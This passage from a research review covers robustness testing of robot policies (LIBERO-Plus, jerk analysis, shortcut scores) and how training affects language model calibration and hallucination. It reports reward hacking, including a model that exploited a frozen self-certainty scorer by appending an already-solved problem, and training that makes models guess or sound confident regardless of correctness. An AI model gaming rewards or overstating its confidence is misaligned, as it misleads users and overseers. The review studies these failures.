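| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| QuoVLA | 99.6% | 90.3% |

The standard scores differ by less than 6 points, while the LIBERO-Plus scores differ by almost 37. Training on altered tasks raised PatchWAM's LIBERO-Plus score to 91.8%, but that score is weaker evidence of a robust skill because the training included the kinds of change in the test. Even after this training, the model succeeded in only 71.0% of attempts when the arm started in a different pose.

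A model can also score higher on a standard test but be much less robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues list results from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, for models whose RoboTwin training used only clean, unaltered scenes. FastWAM succeeded in 77.8% of attempts in clean scenes and 1.9% in randomised ones, while GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded in 66.8% and 67.9%, respectively. The models differ in design and earlier training, so these figures do not show why GigaBrain-0.7 was more robust.

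One of the more robust systems stops and starts as it moves. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The model looks at the camera images, writes out its reasoning and chooses the gripper's next position. The arm moves there and stops while the model reasons again, which takes about four seconds even on a very fast chip. Tang and colleagues compared their model with published results for π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

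| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

Both models lost about 12 points on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees. Their results differed far more when the robot had to change how it moved. In a familiar scene, π0.5 tended to carry out the task it had practised there, even when given a new instruction. A new instruction tests whether the robot can do another task, not whether its skill at the old one is robust. Swapping the objects' positions is closer to a perturbation test, because the instruction stays the same.

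The reasoning model's pauses were useful. When Tang and colleagues set it to reason less before each move, its success rate on the standard tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. Someone judging the two systems by how fluently they moved would probably have preferred π0.5, which was much less robust to swapped positions. The systems also differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't show that pausing makes a robot robust.

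### Jerk in successful attempts

Robustness tests usually compare success rates before and after a change, as Rabanser and colleagues did for software agents. Higham and colleagues instead asked whether a robot that still succeeds after a change also moves the same way as before. They tested π0.5, VLANeXt and OpenVLA-OFT under the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus and analysed only the successful attempts. They tested the first two models on all four task suites, but OpenVLA-OFT only on the Spatial suite, because its success rate had already dropped too far there to continue with the others.

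For each task, the researchers averaged the jerk over the successful attempts and calculated the percentage change from the model's average under standard conditions. They took the median of these changes over the ten tasks in a suite. They did the same for other measures, including how long the attempt took, how far the gripper travelled and how much it opened and closed. The table shows the results for the Spatial suite when the camera angle changed. Peak jerk is the level that the robot exceeded only 5% of the time.

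| Model | Success, standard | Success, new camera angle | Duration | Mean jerk | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +48.7% |
| VLANeXt | 99.2% | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +12.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 43.4% | +15.6% | +35.3% | +68.7% |

π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often, but π0.5's movements became much jerkier. Its gripper also opened and closed 37.8% more, compared with 2.5% for VLANeXt. Extra gripper movement can mean that the robot dropped an object and picked it up again. In one attempt that counted as a success, π0.5 did exactly that with a bowl. The success rate alone would have hidden these differences, which matter to a robot's owner because abrupt movements wear out the arm.

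The researchers also compared the changes in movement with the loss of success across all 63 combinations of model, suite and kind of change. The rank correlation was 0.43 for mean jerk, 0.54 for peak jerk, 0.52 for duration and 0.56 for gripper movement. Conditions that caused more failures also tended to make the successful attempts rougher and slower. The distance the gripper travelled was not correlated with the loss of success (−0.03). The 63 combinations are not fully independent, since they come from only three models and the same 40 tasks.

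The correlation is moderate, with many exceptions. When the researchers reworded the instructions in the Goal suite, VLANeXt's success rate fell from 97.8% to 50.2%, but the mean jerk of its successful attempts fell by 5.0%. An evaluator watching for rising jerk would have missed the problem. A robot that misunderstands an instruction may do the wrong task smoothly, and the analysis excludes failed attempts. Conversely, with a new background in the Long suite, π0.5's jerk rose by 8.2%, yet it succeeded slightly more often than under standard conditions.

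A smaller rise in jerk also doesn't always mean that a model is more robust. In the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under changes to the background, the camera, the starting pose and the image noise, but its jerk rose more in all four cases.

### Smooth from the start, or less smooth under strain

Two claims about smoothness are easy to confuse: that a robot has a robust skill if it moves smoothly in familiar conditions, and that a robot moves less smoothly when it runs into difficulty.

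Higham and colleagues measured how each model's movements changed from its own baseline. They did not test the first claim, because they did not check whether models with a smoother baseline held up better. That test would require many models with similar success on the standard tasks, and three would be too few even if their baseline jerk differed. The memorised movements that Zhou and colleagues describe are a reason to doubt the claim, because robust and brittle models learn from the demonstrations to make the same movements in familiar conditions.

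The study partly supports the second claim. Rising jerk could warn a robot's operator that conditions have become harder, even if nobody knows what has changed. The operator would need a record of the robot's usual jerk on the same task, since some tasks require more abrupt movements than others. But the correlation is based on averages over whole suites of tasks and excludes failed attempts, so it cannot show whether an operator could use jerk to distinguish an attempt that is about to fail from one that will succeed.

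Leaving out failures can also distort the measured change in jerk. Suppose a robot succeeds in all ten attempts under standard conditions. Six are clean, with a jerk of 10. In the other four, the robot fumbles and recovers, with a jerk of 20. The average jerk is 14. Now suppose a new camera angle makes recovery impossible, so the four fumbled attempts fail. The average over successful attempts drops to 10, and the robot appears to move 29% more smoothly, although its success rate has fallen from 100% to 60%.

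Higham and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why successful attempts sometimes became more alike after a change. In the Goal suite, for instance, new lighting reduced the variation in gripper movement by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. They also say the change itself might have narrowed the range of movements, and their data cannot show which explanation is right. A new camera angle instead made jerk, duration and gripper movement more variable for every model in every suite it attempted.

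Higham and colleagues also left out models that fail very often on LIBERO-Plus, because they needed enough successful attempts to analyse. The results may therefore not apply to the most brittle models. All the attempts took place in simulation, and the researchers leave it to later work to test whether physical robots show the same changes.

### A policy that ignores its instructions

Steady behaviour can be misleading even when the success rate is steady too. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two models, π0.5 and ACT, on 28 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. ACT is much smaller than π0.5 and had no earlier training on web data. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, ACT's success rate fell by less than one percentage point on average, while π0.5's fell by 19 points on one-armed tasks and 24 points on two-armed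 ones.

On this test alone, ACT seems to understand language better. But its success rate also barely changed when Morgan and colleagues gave it random words, an instruction for a different task or no instruction at all. They suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. It can still succeed if the scene shows which task to do, for instance because only one task involves a hammer.

On two-armed tasks, π0.5's success rate fell by 64% of its original value with reworded instructions, 72% with none, 88% with an instruction for another task and 91% with random words. The larger drops with less useful instructions show that the model was using them, although it was also sensitive to wording that should not have mattered. ACT was no more robust in general. Changes to the visual input lowered its success rate by about 29 percentage points on average, compared with 8 to 10 for π0.5.

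Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA-OFT, which had coped fairly well with reworded instructions. When they removed the instruction entirely, its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. Coping with reworded instructions is therefore evidence of understanding only if the robot's behaviour also changes when the meaning does.

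Morgan and colleagues also repeated part of their test on a real arm, using ACT on five tasks. They calculated the success rate after each change as a percentage of the rate without it, and the simulated and real results differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. This gives some support for comparing success rates in simulation, but it does not show that changes in jerk would also occur on real robots.

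### Predicting failures from a robot's actions

A monitor could look for inconsistent actions while a robot works. If the robot replans before finishing its current action chunk, the old and new plans cover some of the same moments, and a large difference between their predictions for those moments might be a warning. But a robot that replays a memorised movement could make the same plan both times. Such a monitor might not have flagged the arm that reached for the missing salad dressing.

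Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether a robot's actions change when they should and stay the same when they should not. They take a stored camera image and instruction, edit them, and compare the movements that the model predicts before and after the edit. Some edits should make no difference, such as adding an object away from the gripper's path. Others require a different movement, such as naming another object or showing that the gripper has closed on nothing. Two quantities go into the score:

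R = average size of the change after an irrelevant edit, relative to the size of the correct movement

S = average share of the required change that the model makes after a relevant edit

score = 2 × S × (1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

Both R and S range from 0 to 1. A model that never reacts to edits has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. This would catch a policy like ACT that ignores its instructions. A model with R = 0.2 and S = 0.6 scores 0.69. The robot doesn't have to move during the test, since the model only has to predict its actions.

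The researchers calculated separate scores for visual, language and motor shortcuts, then checked the visual and motor scores against failures on a real robot, using versions of π0.5 trained with different added data. Three versions had nearly the same success rate on ordinary pick-and-place tasks, so the table shows whether the scores give information that the success rate doesn't.

| Addition to the training data | Ordinary success | Visual score | Failures with a distracting object | Motor score | Failures after an empty grasp |
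|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting objects in the wrist-camera images | 52% | 0.51 | 36% | 0.21 | 80% |
| More detailed instructions | 54% | 0.30 | 62% | 0.22 | 78% |
| Relabelled recordings of random and failed movements | 56% | 0.29 | 64% | 0.44 | 44% |

The ordinary success rates do not show these differences. The visual score identifies the version that resisted distraction, and the motor score identifies the one that coped best with an empty gripper. Across all eight combinations of the three additions, including none and all of them, versions with higher visual scores always had fewer distraction failures, and versions with higher motor scores always had fewer failures after an empty grasp.

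This is close to the check that an informative signal has to pass, but the test was favourable. The researchers designed each addition to reduce a particular shortcut, and the scores and failure tests covered the same shortcuts. Each failure rate comes from only 50 attempts, with a margin of error of 11 to 14 points, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. All the versions were also copies of one model.

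Computing the score takes much more preparation than measuring jerk, because someone has to decide which edits are relevant and record an expert's movements with and without each one. Like other perturbation tests, it can reveal only the shortcuts its designers thought of.

### Valid turns without a coherent map

A route planner can be equally convincing one turn at a time. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) took networks of the kind used in language models and trained them on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Given a starting point and a destination, a network produced a list of turns, nearly all of which followed real streets.

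The researchers then tested whether the turns were consistent with a single map. If two routes end at the same junction, the same onward routes should be available from there. The networks often broke this rule. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it was incoherent and included streets that do not exist.

A network can give valid directions without such a map if it has learned which turns usually follow one another on the way to a destination. These patterns work on familiar kinds of routes, but may no longer apply when a detour takes the car to a junction by an unusual sequence of turns. The networks did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours, although the streets and the destination had not changed. A driver with an accurate map could have planned a new route from the next junction.

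## How training changes what confidence and fluent wording mean

Vafa and colleagues' route planners learned to give plausible turns because their training rewarded nothing else. Language models go through several kinds of training that reward different things, so how strongly a confident sentence suggests sound learning depends on which kinds a model has had. If training directly rewards a signal such as confidence or fluency, sound and unsound systems both learn to show it, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

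Most experiments on this question test only whether a model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones after training. But if training makes a model equally confident in every answer, its confidence cannot show which of its skills are brittle either.

### Predicting text rewards honest probabilities

Language models first learn to predict existing text, using the same penalty that made the background classifier 95% confident in its cue. This penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

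Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general version of the argument. If a model gives 70% of its total probability to the texts it rates above some probability threshold, but those texts make up only 60% of real text, scaling all their probabilities down a little would lower the penalty. A model trained to a minimum of the penalty therefore cannot have such a gap, as long as it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. The proof covers one threshold at a time, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would, but it fits the published calibration charts for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

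A calibrated model can still write false statements. If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, the model has to spread its probability over many dates. The program then picks one and states it in an ordinary sentence, which is almost certainly false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that good text predictors should produce such falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that can answer "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

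The same theory explains why the false sentence reads so well. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur millions of times, so a model learns them almost perfectly, while a birthday may appear once or never. Fluent wording therefore shows that a model has learned the language but is weak evidence that it has learned the fact. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities might notice that the model gave the date a low one, but a reader who has only the text cannot.

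### Preference training rewards what people like to read

Most chat models then train on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the standard method, the softmax formula turns the two answers' scores into the predicted chance that raters prefer each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers.

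Suppose raters who cannot check the facts prefer a confident version of an answer to a hesitant one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score the confident version about 0.41 higher (ln(0.6 / 0.4)), whether or not the answer is right. The language model can gain this bonus on every question just by changing its wording.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that training on human feedback rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. Leng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* and found that they favoured responses with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human preference data in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

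But Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and a model that makes fewer mistakes deserves more confidence. Its effect on calibration also depends on which kind of confidence an evaluator measures. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. The GPT-4 charts show token probabilities, so they are not evidence that stated confidence got worse by the same amount.

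### How readers respond to length and assurance

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' default explanations, readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. A reward model trained on such readers' choices could therefore learn to favour length.

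The researchers also rewrote the explanations so that the certainty they expressed matched the model's own probability of being right. Readers' estimates then became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. So readers do use wording as evidence, and it can inform them when it reflects the model's chance of being right.

Confident wording is weak evidence of skill unless training has tied it to accuracy. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence in words, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Predictable text is also weak evidence in long tasks, where the perplexity of an agent's writing barely distinguished success from failure.

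### When a guess costs nothing

Reasoning models also train on problems with checkable answers, and usually earn 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Most benchmarks score models the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this rule "I don't know" can never beat a guess, since even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has an expected score above 0.

Suppose two models face 100 questions. Both have learned the answers to 60, and on the other 40 a guess would be right a quarter of the time. One model guesses on those 40, so it gets 70 right and 30 wrong overall. The other leaves them blank. The table shows their scores when the penalty for each wrong answer is 0, 1 or 3 points.

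| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that always guesses | Model that abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Guessing raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, or above 75% when the penalty is 3 points. The same rule applies when a user decides whether to act on an uncertain answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

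Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add examples from real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced all four models' errors but also their correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

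Critics have questioned how much this argument adds. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter commentary *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the idea is not new, and Kalai and colleagues themselves cite a long history of exams that penalise wrong answers. It is less clear how strongly benchmarks influence models. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence developers, who choose what to train for, and GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can accept a slightly lower score for a model that abstains more.

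The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess, add that it is only 25% sure, and lose no points under right-or-wrong scoring. Because this scoring neither penalizes nor rewards false confidence, experiments are needed to show whether models trained under it become overconfident.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. Training with right-or-wrong rewards raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level.

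A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same figures, since 63% accuracy would leave a gap of 37 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) improved only because the model got more answers right. An evaluator who looked only at the ECE would have concluded that training had made the model's confidence more useful, even though that confidence no longer helped to find mistakes.

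There was little information to lose in that case, because the AUROC started at only 0.54. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss. Training with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems lowered the AUROC from 0.644 to 0.502 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.528 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

However, this does not always happen. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of training to Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned to reason at length. Its average AUROC rose slightly on mathematics, from 0.719 to 0.732, and fell slightly on other subjects, from 0.657 to 0.642. These studies used different starting models, training data and prompts, so we can't tell from them why one model kept its signal and the others lost it.

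When a model's stated confidence stops indicating whether its answers are correct, the rest of its output may still do so. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model, the average probability of the tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.72. For a model trained in the same way on mathematics, token probability was near chance, at 0.52, but a separate network trained to judge the model's written solutions reached 0.78.

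### Paying for honest confidence

The obvious repair is to make the reward depend on confidence as well. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error that the Brier score uses:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.20. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both give an average of 0.60.

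A reward that combines correctness with calibration could in principle encourage a model to give an answer that is certainly wrong and claim 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. A squared-error penalty prevents this. A model whose stated confidence matches its chance p of being right scores p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always scores higher on average. A logarithmic penalty can reward the deliberately wrong answer, which would score 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19.

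The table shows results for the models trained on HotpotQA. The last two columns are averages over six unfamiliar question sets on mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
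| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence a useful signal again, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the unfamiliar questions, it kept most of its advantage in AUROC but not in ECE, which was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. On some of these questions, the model also gave incompatible answers in repeated attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

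RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, so the improvement might have come from the analysis rather than the reward. To check this, Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to write the same kind of analysis. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, which suggests that the reward caused most of the improvement.

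### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues argue that a single figure, such as a pooled AUROC score, mixes up two judgements. Before a model starts to reason, it can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one. Afterwards, it can judge the particular solution it has written. This resembles the difference between recognising a hard task and noticing that an attempt at it has gone wrong.

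CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. For example, if it succeeds in six of eight attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 75% in all eight. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. Squared-error rewards push each stated confidence towards its target, and the model also receives the usual reward for right answers.

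The researchers trained the models on mathematics, then tested them on unfamiliar questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and from two collections of factual questions. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence stated after reasoning with the error under the researchers' own versions of the other two rewards.

| Test and model size | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | CALIBER |
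|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7 billion | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| GPQA, 30 billion | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, 7 billion | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA, 30 billion | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, 7 billion | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA, 30 billion | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE of the three in every row. Its advantage in discrimination was less consistent. For the smaller model, its AUROCs were within 0.02 of RLCR's on all three tests. For the larger model, it was clearly ahead on GPQA (0.731 against 0.618) and TriviaQA (0.857 against 0.808). On SimpleQA, where the models got about 5% of the questions right, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 to 40 points even with CALIBER.

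To test whether the choice of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, so that the early figure had to predict the result of a particular attempt and the late figure the overall success rate. The swap raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on all three unfamiliar tests at both model sizes, but slightly lowered it for the smaller model on the familiar mathematics problems.

Training only the early figure made the larger model behave much like model C. Its ECE on mathematics was low, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, which is close to chance.

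### Models that never try a low number

A model can learn from a confidence reward only if it sometimes states different levels of confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidence levels were below 50%, though many answers were wrong. RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on such problems but did not raise its AUROC. The model shifted between a few high confidence levels instead of learning to use the whole scale. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

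The researchers trace this to the way reinforcement learning updates a model. In a simplified version, the push towards stating a particular figure is

push = probability of stating it × (its average reward − the average reward overall)

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 99% of its attempts and 40% confidence in the other 1%. Stating 40% gets a much higher reward, but the push towards it is only about 0.003 because the model so rarely does so. If the model stated each figure half the time, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

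Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each attempt with a target halfway between the success rate on that problem and the result of the attempt. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for successes and 30% for failures. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises giving low figures as often as high ones. It learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the successful ones.

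The table shows averages over eight unfamiliar sets of questions, mostly factual, after training on mathematics.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Combining it with RLCR improved both measures. Wang and colleagues also improved both by combining CalibSFT with four other confidence rewards, although AUROC on unfamiliar questions sometimes rose by less than one percentage point.

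In a further test, they trained Qwen3-8B to describe its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a number. With RLCR, these words had an AUROC of 0.736 on mathematics and 0.642 on the unfamiliar questions, and starting from CalibSFT raised this to 0.796 and 0.677. Numbers from 0 to 100% did better, at 0.863 and 0.713, partly because three words produce many ties. Words can therefore carry information about correctness, but here the model had been trained to choose them accurately.

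### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

Some developers have instead trained models to maximise confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models without an answer key by rewarding *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its whole vocabulary. This is similar to the token confidence that DeepConf uses, but it covers every possible token instead of the top few. The models improved about as much on mathematics as models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and more on computer code.

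A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer to each question 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time. The favourite is right on 70 questions out of 100, and the alternative is right on the other 30. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If training makes it give its favourite answer every time, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model is then as certain on the 30 questions it always gets wrong as on the 70 it gets right. Further training of the same kind can't raise accuracy any more, because the model already gives its favourite answer every time.

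Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty still differed between right and wrong answers after training. But when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the model learned to exploit the reward by ending its answer with a second problem that it had already solved. This raised the average certainty without improving the solution. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in their experiments.

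Later work suggests that the gains can be temporary. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that several rewards based on a model's own certainty improved performance early in training, sometimes as much as right-or-wrong rewards did, but that performance fell below its starting level with more training. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little even early on.

### Unfamiliar questions are not perturbation tests

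The main experiments on RLCR, CALIBER and CalibSFT do not include a perturbation test. Moving from mathematics to trivia changes the subject, the difficulty and the knowledge required at once. Good calibration after such a move is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model would still solve a problem after an irrelevant change to it. The improvement on code in Zhao and colleagues' study has the same limitation.

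Finlay and colleagues had the data for such a test but did not run it. They asked each GPQA question 12 times with the answer options in different orders, to even out any preference for a position, and then pooled the results. Comparing the answers and confidence across orders for each question could have shown which correct answers depended on the order.

These rewards would not stop a model from being confident because of a shortcut. The RLCR formula, for example, uses only the stated confidence and the verdict on the answer. If the background matched the label in 95% of pictures, a classifier that relied on the background would get the highest reward by stating 95% confidence, just as it did under ordinary training. A faulty verdict would make this worse. Zhang and colleagues experimented with a checking program that accepted any multiple of 5, and a confidence reward based on that program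 would have taught the model to be confident in any answer that was a multiple of 5.

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut could add training examples in which the cue fails. This would lower the background classifier's confidence, just as a correction curve fitted to random backgrounds would. Damani and colleagues did something similar when they deleted paragraphs from HotpotQA, leaving many questions where a confident answer would usually be wrong. They knew which paragraphs mattered because the dataset marks them, but few real tasks have such labels.
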